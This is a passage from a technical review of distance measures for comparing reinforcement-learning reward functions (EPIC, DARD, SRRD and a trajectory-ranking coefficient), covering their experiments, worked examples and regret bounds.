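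Gleave and colleagues correctly argue that any black-box method, including the retraining test, can only evaluate a reward on the transitions it visits, but methods differ in which transitions they visit. An agent in training searches for high reward, so it tends to find places where a reward is wrongly high, and the retraining test did detect the error in Mirage. A fixed set of recordings involves no such search.

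### Four deliberately bad distributions

Gleave and colleagues also tried four coverage distributions that nobody would recommend.

- Shuffled: draw states, actions and next states independently from the random policy's recordings, which produces impossible moves.
- Noise: draw each component of the state and next state from a normal distribution, and the action from a uniform one.
- Jail: record the random policy inside a square 0.09 wide, with the goal 0.5 away.
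- Wrong corner: record a policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal.

The EPIC distances from the ground truth, again multiplied by 1,000, were as follows.

| Reward | Shuffled | Noise | Jail | Wrong corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 128 | 398 | 705 | 206 |
| Preference comparison | 147 | 433 | 463 | 349 |
| AIRL, state only | 573 | 541 | 713 | 710 |
| AIRL, state and action | 771 | 628 | 558 | 669 |
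| Mirage | 42.4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

According to the paper's text, EPIC's ranking of the learned rewards changes under only one of the four distributions, while NPEC's changes under two. In the table, however, EPIC's ranking also changes under two, the same two as NPEC's and ERC's. In the jail, the preference reward comes first and regression falls to third. Under the wrong-corner recordings, the two AIRL rewards swap places, and the gap between them, 669 against 710, is far larger than the sampling error. NPEC's ranking changes more under these recordings, with regression moving from first place to third.

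The jail also makes a good reward look bad. The regression reward has a distance of 705, which corresponds to a correlation of almost zero, yet a policy trained on it does nearly as well as one trained on the ground truth. The true reward probably varies little within such a small square. Because EPIC standardises both rewards before comparing them, small fitting errors can outweigh that variation.

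Very broad coverage has a drawback too, since it makes good and bad rewards harder to tell apart. Under noise, the worst of the four learned rewards is only 1.6 times as far from the ground truth as the best, compared with 22 times under random recordings, because much of the sample consists of moves that cannot happen. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage over plausible transitions, and they consider the mixed recordings a good compromise. They tried seven distributions in PointMaze, and Mirage is the closest reward to the ground truth under all of them except the mixed one.

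### When the data lack most transitions

These tests assume that the engineer can look up the reward of any transition. Sometimes the engineer has only a log, such as a hospital's patient records, with rewards for only the transitions that happened. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) calls this problem transition sparsity. It can be severe even in a tiny environment. A grid of 100 cells with four actions has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can produce at most 400 of them, or 1%.

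Missing transitions damage EPIC because the formula removes shaping by averaging over all moves out of s and all moves out of s'. The usual estimate divides by the full number of moves even when the log contains only some. Let u be the share of moves out of s' that the log contains, v the share of moves out of s, and m the average potential. Apart from a constant, canonicalising then leaves behind

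γ(1 − u)Φ(s') − (1 − v)Φ(s) + γ(γu − v)m.

If nothing is missing, u = v = 1 and only a constant remains, which the correlation ignores. If everything is missing, the whole shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) remains.

In the A, B, C example, one missing transition is enough to change the distance between the true reward and its shaped version with Φ = (3, 0, 0). If the log lacks the move from A to C, the shaped reward's average for leaving A is estimated as (1.7 − 2)/3 = −0.1, when it should be −1.1. Over the eight remaining transitions, the distance between the shaped and unshaped rewards is then 0.22 instead of 0. Dividing by the two moves from A that the log does contain, instead of by three, reduces the distance to 0.08. Nyanhongo and colleagues also found that this second way of averaging generally works better when data are sparse.

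A simulation with eight states illustrates the problem. The reward is 1 everywhere plus random shaping, so the canonical value of any one transition should be the same in all 1,000 runs. With every transition present, the standard deviation of EPIC's value across runs was 0. It rose to 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and to 7.36 with 77% missing.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduced DARD, a distance that is less affected by this problem because it averages only over states that can follow s or s'. But one of its averages requires transitions from the states that follow s to the states that follow s', which may be rare in a log. DARD's distances also differ in scale between random and expert recordings, because its samples stay close to the coverage distribution.

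### A canonical form for sparse data

Nyanhongo and colleagues propose the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD). It keeps the Pearson distance and changes the canonical reward to

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)
+ γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ contains the states that follow s', and S₂ contains the non-terminal states that follow s. S₃ contains the starting state of every transition in the log, and S₄ contains all the states that follow those in S₃. S₅ and S₆ contain the states that follow those in S₁ and S₂, respectively.

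The first line has the same form as EPIC but averages over states that actually came next. Since the four sets can differ, the potentials no longer cancel, leaving the average of γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄). Each term in the second line starts from one of these sets and cancels its potential. These terms also introduce the potentials of S₅ and S₆, which cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the log contains every possible transition, all the sets coincide and SRRD gives the same canonical reward as EPIC.

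The last two averages can still need moves that never happened, so some shaping may remain. Nyanhongo and colleagues bound what remains, relative to the size of the rewards, by M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest reward. The proof assumes that the two logs contain the same transitions, that their rewards differ only by shaping, and that they include almost all moves from a state to its natural successors.

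These bounds are weak evidence for SRRD. In the proof's worst case, the remaining shaping is at most 2M for all three methods. The bounds differ only because the proof divides by Z times the number of reward terms left in each formula, so the divisors are 2Z, 3Z and 6Z. Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that actual performance may not follow the order of the bounds. A better reason to expect SRRD to do well is that the shaping it leaves consists of averages over states two steps further on. These should vary less from one transition to the next than the potentials of s and s' themselves, which EPIC can leave.

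SRRD also requires more computation, because the number of reward evaluations grows with N_V × N_M² instead of N_V × N_M. At the batch size of 4,096 that Gleave and colleagues used for their quick version of EPIC, this is up to about 69 billion evaluations instead of 17 million. And because SRRD averages over successors in the log, it depends on the dynamics of the environment the data came from, unlike EPIC.

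### How SRRD performed

In their first experiment, Nyanhongo and colleagues used two domains on a 20 × 20 grid, one with a moving agent and one with a ball that avoids obstacles. They compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself, so the correct distance was always 0. The shaping was one to five times the size of the reward. They sampled transitions with a random policy, using from 1 to 2,000 runs, and averaged 200 trials at each setting. When the agent sometimes jumped to a random cell, SRRD's distance fell towards 0 fastest as the sample grew, generally followed by DARD and then EPIC. When the agent could only move to neighbouring cells, the sample always covered less than 10% of all combinations of state, action and next state, and EPIC did almost as badly as a correlation without canonicalisation.

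This experiment contains only equivalent rewards, so a distance that always returned 0 would have got a perfect score. The second experiment also tests whether the distances can tell different rewards apart. The researchers took agents with different behaviour, such as expert and novice players of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and computed several rewards for each agent from its trajectories. A classifier then predicted which agent a reward came from, using the nearest rewards with known labels. Seven domains and four ways of obtaining rewards gave 28 combinations.

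SRRD had the highest accuracy in 23 of them. Its advantage was statistically significant over EPIC in 22 and over DARD in 24. Many gains were small. For one kind of learned reward in the strategy game StarCraft II, SRRD scored 74.8% and EPIC 74.1%. The largest gain was in a simulated drone battle, with 78.3% against 63.7%. Identifying agents is a different task from predicting transfer, and the test did not involve training a policy on any of the rewards in a changed environment.

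Adding random noise of up to five times the largest reward made all the distances, including SRRD, do about as badly as a plain correlation. Filling in the missing rewards by regression helped when the reward was a simple polynomial of the state and action, but usually hurt when it was sinusoidal or random.

The third test used a 15 × 15 grid and compared two differently shaped samples of the same reward, so the correct distance was again 0. SRRD gave distances of 0.56 to 0.64, depending on the policy that collected the data, and about 0.58 even when the sample included every feasible move. EPIC and DARD gave 0.63 to 0.70. Nyanhongo and colleagues treat 0.58 as the benchmark for judging the sampling policies, but it is close to the 0.71 expected for unrelated rewards. SRRD can leave much of the shaping in place on a grid where agents move one cell at a time.

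### Current practice and newer measures

Recent users of EPIC often choose narrow coverage. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) learns rewards for robot tasks from videos and computes EPIC on states from runs of a policy trained on expert demonstrations. On four simulated tasks, its EPIC distances are between 0.47 and 0.54, compared with 0.56 to 0.71 for three other methods. These distances measure agreement along the path of a competent robot, the kind of coverage that gave Mirage a distance of almost zero. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) instead computes EPIC under both a uniform and an expert distribution, and makes its expert slightly random to widen the coverage.

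A newer alternative drops transitions and compares rankings of whole trajectories. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula as

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

where P is the number of trajectory pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, Q the number they rank in opposite ways, and X₀ and Y₀ the numbers of pairs that only the reward or only the person ranks as ties. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement.

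*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient instead of the retraining test because training policies in its environments is too expensive. It argues that, given a large and diverse set of trajectories, the coefficient covers the ranking of all trajectories, while retraining reveals only the top-ranked ones. In the A, B, C example, with one trajectory ending in each state, the learned reward ranks two of the three pairs correctly, so the coefficient is 1/3. Without the trajectory that ends in C, the coefficient is 1.

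## Impossible transitions and the distance that uses a transition model

EPIC's formula averages over random next states, so it evaluates both reward functions on impossible transitions even when every transition in the coverage distribution is possible. A hand-written reward function usually gives them sensible values, but a learned one, trained only on possible transitions, may not.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* gives a home robot teleporting across a room as an example of an impossible transition. The problem is worse in scenes with several moving objects. If EPIC pairs two random states from a simulation of bouncing balls, every ball changes its position and velocity at once.

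### How errors on impossible moves enter the distance

Suppose a learned reward equals the ground truth on every possible move and has an error e(s, a, s') on the impossible ones. Write ē(s) for the average error over the random moves out of s. Because EPIC's formula only adds and averages rewards, the two canonical rewards differ on a possible move by

γē(s') − ē(s),

apart from a constant. This is potential shaping, with ē as the potential. The step that should remove shaping has added some, and the Pearson distance then counts it as a real difference.

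The added term is harmless if ē is the same in every state, but ē usually varies. If a model overrates long jumps, for example, ē is larger at the edge of a room than in the middle, because random jumps from the edge are longer on average.

### How DARD works

The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) requires a transition model T, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. An engineer can write this model by hand, take it from a simulator or learn it from data. DARD replaces EPIC's random next states with predicted ones:

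C_T(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')].

A is a random action, S' is a state that T predicts after s, and S'' is a state that T predicts after s'. The table shows how the three averages remove a shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

| Term | Moves it averages over | Effect on shaping |
|---|---|---|
| γE[R(s', A, S'')] | predicted moves out of s' | cancels γΦ(s'), leaves γ²Φ(S'') |
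| −E[R(s, A, S')] | predicted moves out of s | cancels −Φ(s), leaves −γΦ(S') |
| −γE[R(S', A, S'')] | moves from a successor of s to a successor of s' | cancels both leftovers |

In EPIC, the leftover shaping terms are the same for every transition, so they don't affect the Pearson correlation. In DARD they vary with s and s', so the last average has to remove them for each transition separately. This cancellation doesn't rely on any property of T, so it works even if the transition model is wrong.

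Take a corridor of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, where a robot can step one cell left or right. The true reward is zero everywhere, and somebody has shaped it with the potential Φ(x) = x² and γ = 0.9. The shaped reward for moving from cell 1 to cell 2 is 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6. The predicted moves out of cell 2 lead to cells 1 and 3 and have an average reward of 0.5. Those out of cell 1 lead to cells 0 and 2 and average 0.8. The last term covers the moves from cells 0 and 2 to cells 1 and 3, which average 2.5. DARD's formula gives

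2.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.9 × 2.5 = 0,

which is the true reward.

DARD still leaves the training data in its last term, which pairs a successor S' of s with a successor S'' of s', even though S'' may not be reachable from S' in one step. In the corridor, one of the term's four moves goes from cell 0 to cell 3, which is impossible in one step. But this jump is only three cells long and stays close to the robot. With a uniform D_S, EPIC averages over all ten cells as next states, although the robot can reach only two of them in one step from either cell 1 or cell 2.

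Wulfe and colleagues spread the random actions evenly over the whole range, because an agent in training may try any of them. In their first environment they used eight values for each of two action dimensions, which makes 64 actions. Computing the last average takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 rewards per transition, or about 410 million for a sample of 100,000 transitions. That is less than half of what EPIC needs at its full setting, but the number of actions grows quickly with each added dimension. Eight values for each of six robot joints would make 262,144 actions, so an engineer would have to sample actions instead of using them all.

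### Bouncing Balls and Reacher

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, which roughly imitates traffic, an agent steers towards a goal while avoiding other balls that move at random. The agent earns a reward each time it gets close enough to the goal, and the simulation then moves both the agent and the goal. In Reacher, a robot arm with two controls moves its tip to a target. The reward combines a bonus for being at the target with penalties for distance and for large actions.

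In each environment they compared the ground truth with five other rewards:

- Shaped: the ground truth plus potential shaping based on the distance to the goal.
- Feasibility: the shaped reward on possible moves, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 on impossible ones.
- Regression: a neural network that learned the shaped reward from recorded transitions.
- Shuffled regression: the same kind of network, trained on states paired with random actions and next states, which are the moves EPIC uses.
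- Preference comparison: a network that learned from comparisons of trajectories, which the researchers generated from the true returns.

They trained a policy on each reward and scored it with the ground-truth reward, repeating the procedure with five random seeds. The distances below are multiplied by 1,000 and were computed from transitions recorded from random actions.

| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
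|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 9.61 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Feasibility | 0 | 642 | 12.2 | 0 | 529 | 83.4 |
| Shuffled regression | 12.3 | 14.4 | 11.9 | 30.9 | 27.3 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 28.4 | 690 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 182 | 82.3 |
| Preference comparison | 110 | 697 | 10.8 | 63.5 | 165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, the regression reward has an EPIC distance of 690, close to the 710 expected for unrelated rewards, and a DARD distance of 28.4. The policy trained on the regression reward earned 12.0, more than the 9.61 earned by the policy trained on the ground truth, so the EPIC distance is badly misleading here. The regression reward probably did better because it had learned the shaping, which makes training easier.

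Shuffled regression, which trains the network on the kind of transitions EPIC uses, is the best evidence that impossible transitions cause EPIC's error. It reduces the network's EPIC distance from 690 to 14.4 in Bouncing Balls and from 182 to 27.3 in Reacher. However, it requires reward labels for impossible transitions, which a simulator with a known reward function can supply but human demonstrations cannot.

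EPIC's error in Bouncing Balls is due in large part to the experiment's design. Wulfe and colleagues deliberately chose inputs that would make the reward network fail on unfamiliar transitions. One input is a squared distance between s and s', which goes far outside its normal range when balls teleport. In Reacher, the network received the plain state, action and next state, and EPIC's distance for the regression reward was 182.

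Reacher also tests whether a distance can identify a bad reward. The policy trained on the preference reward earned 32.8, against 82.3 for the regression reward, yet the preference reward has the smaller EPIC distance from the true reward, 165 against 182. The standard errors of these distances are about 4 and 11, so another set of seeds could reverse the order. It is safer to conclude that EPIC could not distinguish the two rewards than that it ranked them wrongly.

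DARD ranks regression and preference comparison correctly, with distances of 49.7 and 63.5. The standard errors are about 2, so the order is reliable, but the distance rises by only about a quarter while the return falls by 60%. Going from shuffled regression to regression raises the distance more, from 30.9 to 49.7, with no loss of return. An engineer could not tell from the DARD distances alone that the return starts to fall somewhere between 50 and 64.

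With transitions recorded from an expert, DARD again ranks the two Reacher rewards correctly (184 against 251), and EPIC again gives them nearly equal distances (175 against 170). The distances have changed so much that a threshold set on one kind of recording could not be used on the other.

Wulfe and colleagues also tried 128 random rewards in Reacher, to cover a wider range than a handful of fairly good ones. Each was a weighted sum of the three parts of the true reward, and the weight on reaching the target could be negative. Small DARD distances generally went with high returns, but much of this pattern came from the sign of the target weight. When it is negative, the agent learns to stay away from the target, which almost any sensible measure would detect. Some rewards had a small distance but a low return because they were so sparse that training failed, which is a false negative of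 the retraining test. They did not run EPIC on these 128 rewards.

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DARD as more predictive and accurate than EPIC. The experiments comparing the two support this for learned rewards in an environment that stays the same. Every policy was trained and run under the dynamics that produced the reward data, so the returns don't measure transfer.

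### Noise on impossible moves as an error or a warning

The Feasibility reward is equivalent to the ground truth on every move the agent can make. DARD gives it a distance of 0, while EPIC gives it 642 in Bouncing Balls and 529 in Reacher.

The plain Pearson distance between the shaped reward and the ground truth, with no canonicalisation, is also 642. The formula should produce this result because the noise averages out to nearly zero over thousands of impossible moves, so EPIC has almost nothing to subtract and leaves the shaping in place. DARD's distance of exactly zero suggests that the researchers' feasibility test was lenient enough to accept the slightly impossible moves in DARD's last term.

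If the dynamics stay fixed, the large distance EPIC gives between Feasibility and the ground truth is misleading. The agent never makes the moves on which Feasibility's reward is noise, and the policies trained on it earned 12.2 and 83.4, at least as much as those trained on the ground truth. An engineer who relied on EPIC's distance would reject a good reward function.

If the dynamics may change, a large distance between two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions can be a valid warning. A new environment may allow those transitions, and the reward on them is noise. Wulfe and colleagues accept this, and say that without further information about the dynamics one could justifiably call two such rewards different.

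DARD can miss an error in the hall with rooms A, B and C, where the true rewards are 3, 2 and 0. Suppose door C was locked while engineers learned the reward, and the learned reward happens to be 10 for entering C but is correct everywhere else. If DARD uses a transition model of the locked hall and recordings from it, it never evaluates an entry into C and returns 0. After somebody unlocks the door, a robot trained on the learned reward goes to C, and its regret is 3, the largest possible.

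EPIC misses this mistake too if the engineer takes its state distribution from recordings in the locked hall. The experiments in Bouncing Balls and Reacher also took the state distribution from recorded data. EPIC compares rewards on new transitions between states already in the data, so it doesn't cover every possible change of dynamics.

The warning from EPIC is also hard to interpret because it covers absurd moves as well as plausible ones. A stronger motor or a missing wall might let an agent move somewhat further in one step, but no realistic change would make every ball in a scene teleport. A reader can't tell from a distance of 642 which kind of move caused it.

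An engineer who knows the new environment can instead compute the distance using that environment's dynamics. Skalse and colleagues point out that their distances, which also depend on the dynamics, allow this, and DARD's formula does too. Either distance then tests the learned reward on unfamiliar transitions that the agent will be able to make.

### When the transition model is wrong

Wulfe and colleagues examine how an inaccurate transition model affects DARD. If two rewards are equivalent on all transitions, possible and impossible, their distance is 0 whatever the model predicts. If they are equivalent only on possible transitions, a model that predicts impossible ones can make the distance greater than 0.

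A transition model that leaves out possible moves is more dangerous, because it can hide a real difference between rewards. Collisions are rare in driving data, so a learned model might never predict one, and two rewards that differ only on collisions could then look equivalent. If the coverage distribution included recorded collisions, DARD would still detect the difference, because it always includes the reward of the recorded move.

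Repeating both experiments with neural networks as transition models barely changed most distances. In Bouncing Balls, for example, the distance for the regression reward rose from 28.4 to 29.0. The exception was Reacher with expert recordings, where the distance fell from 184 to 143 for the regression reward and from 251 to 210 for the preference reward.

An expert keeps the arm's tip near the target, where a tiny movement determines whether the arm gets its bonus. The network predicted movements that were slightly too large, which often took the tip clearly out of range, where the reward is easier to learn. Its predictions therefore left out many of the moves on which the rewards differed, so both learned rewards looked better than they were. The error is hard to notice in a video on the project page of *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, where the predicted and actual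 positions of the arm overlap almost perfectly except in some cases, such as fast movements.

### Rewards that change slowly from state to state

DARD did badly in PointMaze, the maze that Gleave and colleagues used to test EPIC. With random recordings, it gave a regression reward a distance of 195 from the ground truth, compared with 14.8 for EPIC. With expert recordings, the distances were 480 for DARD and 34.2 for EPIC.

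The formula explains why. If a reward r depends only on the current state, DARD's transformation reduces to

γ(r(s') − E[r(S')]),

which measures how much better the state reached is than the average state the agent could have reached. In PointMaze the agent moves only a short distance in each time step, so all the reachable states have almost the same reward. The transformed reward is then close to zero, and because the Pearson distance rescales whatever is left, small fitting errors dominate.

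Wulfe and colleagues tested this explanation by making each time step five times as long. DARD's distance fell to 16.3 with random recordings, compared with 6.34 for EPIC. For the same reason, they had given Reacher longer time steps and the bonus for reaching the target. Both of DARD's favourable results therefore come from environments where neighbouring moves earn clearly different rewards. DARD does not work well in the common case of robots that run at short time steps with a smooth reward, such as the distance to a goal.

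PointMaze is also a favorable test for EPIC. The environment's true reward does not depend on the next state, so the learned rewards mostly do not either, and impossible next states have little effect on EPIC's distances.

### What the transformation does to a reward

EPIC's canonical reward is always a shaped version of the original, but Skalse and colleagues point out that DARD's transformed reward generally is not, because its last term depends jointly on s and s' in a way that γΦ(s') − Φ(s) cannot. The transformed reward may rank policies differently from the original, and transforming it again may change it further. They also note that DARD has no regret bound, which would guarantee that a small distance limits how much return a policy can lose, and they worry that two rewards could be close under DARD and still lead to very different behaviour.

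A small example shows that the worry is justified. A robot in a lobby can enter a left corridor, which leads only to room X, a right corridor, which leads only to room Y, or a cupboard. Once it enters a room or the cupboard, it stays there. Each step earns 5 if it ends in X, 1 in Y, 0 in a corridor and −1 in the cupboard. A learned reward swaps the values of X and Y.

For a reward that depends only on the state reached, DARD's transformation is r(s') − E[r(S')]. In the corridors and rooms the robot has only one possible next state, so the reward equals its average and the result is 0. In the lobby, the learned reward gives the same three values as the true one. The transformed rewards are identical on every possible move, so the DARD distance is 0. But with γ = 0.9, the best policy goes to X for a return of 45, while a policy trained on the learned reward goes to Y for a return of 9.

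DARD's distance is 0 here because it compares each move with the alternatives available at that moment, and the robot never chooses directly between X and Y. This happens even though the dynamics did not change and the transition model was perfect, so DARD's distance cannot bound regret. EPIC's distance for the same two reward functions is 0.68 if every combination of place and action has equal weight.

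Skalse and colleagues also show that impossible transitions can still affect DARD. In their example, three states form a ring, and every action leads to the next state. Two reward functions both give 0 on possible moves, but on impossible moves one gives 1 for the first action and the other gives 1 for the second. Every policy has the same return under both, yet the DARD distance between them is positive. The example requires a coverage distribution that includes impossible moves, which Wulfe and colleagues avoided by using recorded transitions. Recorded transitions do not remove the problem entirely, however. In the corridor of ten cells, DARD still uses the reward for a jump from cell 0 to cell 3 when it evaluates a recorded step from cell 1 to cell 2.

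DARD's advantage over EPIC is smaller in other groups' tests than in its original experiments. In the random environments of Skalse and colleagues, its correlation with regret was 0.782, against 0.778 for EPIC. Those rewards were not learned, so they had no unreliable values on impossible transitions for DARD to avoid. When Nyanhongo and colleagues used the distances to identify agents from their rewards, DARD was more accurate than EPIC in 12 of 28 combinations and less accurate in 16. Six of the 12 wins came from the two simplest domains, a grid and a version of Bouncing Balls. Nyanhongo and colleagues had no separate transition model and took successor states from the recorded data, so their result is better evidence about DARD on sparse logs than about DARD with a good simulator.

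## What a small EPIC distance guarantees in an unseen environment

Unlike DARD, EPIC has a regret bound, which Gleave and colleagues proved. It holds in any environment with the same finite state and action sets and the same discount factor, including environments that were unknown when the distance was computed.

Let R_A be the true reward, R_B the learned one and D the EPIC distance between them. Put an agent in the new environment and give it an optimal policy for R_B. Its regret under R_A is at most

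16K‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ).

The distance is symmetric, so the same argument limits the regret under R_B of a policy that is optimal for R_A. Gleave and colleagues suggest that engineers could use this when no ground truth exists. They could train several reward models, group those that are close together, examine one model in a group with interpretability tools, and apply some of what they learn to the others in that group.

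### What each factor measures

‖R_A‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward over the coverage distribution. The bound includes it because regret depends on the scale of the reward, which does not affect the EPIC distance D. If a user measures reward in cents instead of euros, every regret grows a hundredfold while D stays the same.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, which accounts for errors that add up over time. It equals 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

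K measures how well the coverage distribution covers what the two optimal policies do in the new environment. It is a number large enough that, for every transition and every time step t,

K × (weight of the transition in the coverage distribution) ≥ (probability that the policy makes the transition at step t).

This must hold for both the policy optimal under R_A and the policy optimal under R_B. If either policy is certain to make a particular move at step 5, and that move has 1% of the coverage weight, K is at least 100. If the move has no weight, no K is large enough and the theorem guarantees nothing. This happens in the A, B, C example when the recordings leave out C and somebody blocks A, even though the distance is 0.

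### Why the bound holds under any dynamics

The proof starts by standardising the two canonical rewards to get Z_A and Z_B. The EPIC distance D is half the root-mean-square difference between them over the coverage distribution. The mean absolute difference is never larger than the root-mean-square difference, so it is at most 2D.

Now take one of the two optimal policies. At any step, it makes each transition with a probability of at most K times the coverage weight, so the average gap along its path is at most 2KD per step. Adding up the discounted steps, its return under Z_A differs from its return under Z_B by at most

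Δ = 2KD/(1 − γ).

Write G_A and G_B for the returns under Z_A and Z_B, and π_A and π_B for the two optimal policies. Then

G_A(π_B) ≥ G_B(π_B) − Δ ≥ G_B(π_A) − Δ ≥ G_A(π_A) − 2Δ.

The middle step holds because π_B is optimal for Z_B, and the other two steps each replace one reward with the other, which changes the return by at most Δ. The regret on the standardised scale is therefore at most 2Δ, or 4KD/(1 − γ). Returning to the original scale multiplies this by the norm of the canonical reward, which is at most 4‖R_A‖₂ because EPIC's formula adds four terms, each with norm at most ‖R_A‖₂. Multiplying the two factors of 4 gives the 16 in the bound.

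The dynamics enter this argument only through K. The distance contains no transition probabilities, and canonicalising changes a reward only by shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. If the coverage distribution gives equal weight to every combination of state, action and next state, K is at most the number of combinations, |S|²|A|, so the same distance gives a guarantee for any dynamics.

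The theorem concerns optimal policies, which real training rarely finds. Skalse and colleagues extended it to any two policies. If π₂ does at least as well as π₁ under the learned reward, then switching from π₁ to π₂ lowers the return under the true reward by at most a constant times ‖R_A‖₂ D. The constant does not depend on the dynamics or the starting states.

### How loose the bound is

In the A, B, C example, the true rewards for arriving in each state were (2, 1, 0), the learned ones were (2, 0, 1) and the EPIC distance was 0.5. With three actions, one for each destination, there are 27 combinations of state, action and next state. An agent that starts in a known state and moves without error makes one of them with certainty, so K = 27 under uniform coverage. The true reward has a root-mean-square size of 1.29. With γ = 0.9, the bound is

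16 × 27 × 1.29 × 10 × 0.5 ≈ 2,800.

No policy can lose more than 20 in this environment, the difference between always arriving in A and always arriving in C. When somebody blocks A, the actual regret is 10. The regret bound falls below 20 only if the EPIC distance is under 0.0036, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.9999.

Larger environments make this worse. In a grid of 100 cells with four actions, a reward of 1 for arriving in one goal cell, and γ = 0.99, K can reach 40,000. The reward has a root-mean-square size of 0.1, so the bound on regret is 6.4 million times D. The largest possible regret is 100, so only a distance below 0.000016 guarantees anything. In PointMaze, the sampled distance between the ground truth and itself was about 0.00005, which is above that threshold.

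A better coverage distribution reduces K, and Gleave and colleagues note that the bound is tightest when the coverage resembles what the optimal policies do. But K cannot become very small. If a policy walks through 20 different cells without error, any coverage distribution gives at least one of those 20 moves a weight of 5% or less, so K is at least 20. Finding K for a particular environment also requires the optimal policy for the learned reward there, which the distance is meant to avoid training. Without that policy, an engineer has to assume the worst case.

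The constant 16 is so large partly because the last step of the proof replaces the size of the canonical reward with 4‖R_A‖₂, which is usually much larger. Without that step, the bound is 4KσD/(1 − γ), where σ is the standard deviation of the canonical true reward over the coverage distribution. In the A, B, C example, this lowers the bound from 2,800 to about 440.

Some of EPIC's theory breaks down for recorded transitions. In the proof of the bound, the step that bounds the canonical reward by 4‖R_A‖₂ fails for them. Using σ avoids that step, so this version of the bound also holds for recorded transitions, provided that K exists.

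### Continuous environments

K usually does not exist when states are continuous, as a robot's positions and speeds are. An optimal policy may follow a single curve through the state space, and a broad coverage distribution gives such a curve zero probability. A learned reward could therefore be badly wrong all along the curve without changing the EPIC distance.

To exclude this case, Gleave and colleagues assume that the rewards are Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the transition can change the reward only in proportion, by at most a factor L. If the learned reward is accurate at most points in a region, it then cannot be far off anywhere inside it. Their bound for this case is

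16‖R_A‖₂ (αD/(1 − γ) + L Σ γᵗB(t)).

B(t) measures how far the coverage distribution's transitions must be moved to match the policy's transitions at step t, when each coverage transition may count up to α times. The second term does not shrink with D. Regret still provably goes to zero as D does, if the coverage distribution has a positive minimum density everywhere.

The statement of this bound mistakenly defines L as a Lipschitz constant for the original rewards, but the proof applies L to the standardised ones. Under the stated definition, halving both rewards would halve the regret but cut the second term to a quarter, so the bound would fail for small enough rewards. The Lipschitz assumption also excludes some common rewards, such as PointMass's sparse reward, because no finite L allows its jump from 0 to 1.

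The second term explains Mirage, the false reward whose EPIC distance was almost zero under expert recordings. The policy trained on it went to the mirage, far from anything in those recordings, so B(t) was large.

### Low error on the training data

Most engineers check a learned reward with a simpler measure, its average error on held-out data. Part of EPIC's proof also bounds regret in terms of this error. If ε is the average absolute difference between the true and learned rewards over the data distribution, the regret is at most 2Kε/(1 − γ), where K is defined as before, but for the data distribution. If the data include every transition, K is finite, so a small enough error guarantees a small regret.

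How small the distance must be to guarantee a good policy depends on the environment. Suppose a robot can enter one of 1,000 rooms. One room gives a reward of 1, the others are empty and give 0, and the data contain equal numbers of entries into each. A learned reward is correct everywhere except in one empty room, which it scores as 2. Its average error is only 0.002, but a robot trained on it goes to that empty room and gets a true reward of 0. For an empty room to score at least as high as the good one, the errors on those two rooms must add up to at least 1, so an average error below 0.001 would have ruled this out. With a million rooms, the average error would have to be below one in a million.

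Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved general results of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A sufficiently low expected error on the data distribution guarantees low worst-case regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a learned reward can reach that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. They call this an error-regret mismatch and attribute it mainly to the distribution shift that occurs when a policy optimises the learned reward. They also show that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, as developers commonly do when fine-tuning language models on human preferences.

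Unlike average error, EPIC ignores shaping and scaling that don't change which policies are optimal, but both measures can be small despite large errors on rare transitions. A change in dynamics can make this worse by leading the policy to states that no policy could reach in the environment where the engineers collected their data.

### Regret relative to what can be gained

Skalse and colleagues raise another objection to the bound, which would hold even if its constants were small. The bound measures regret against ‖R_A‖₂, the typical size of the reward over the coverage distribution. They argue that regret should instead be compared with the attainable range, the return of the best policy in the environment minus the return of the worst. If that range is 1, a policy that loses 1 unit of return has done badly, even if rewards that no policy can collect make ‖R_A‖₂ large.

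They call a distance d sound in a given environment if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards R₁ and R₂ and all policies π₁ and π₂ where π₂ does at least as well as π₁ under R₂,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

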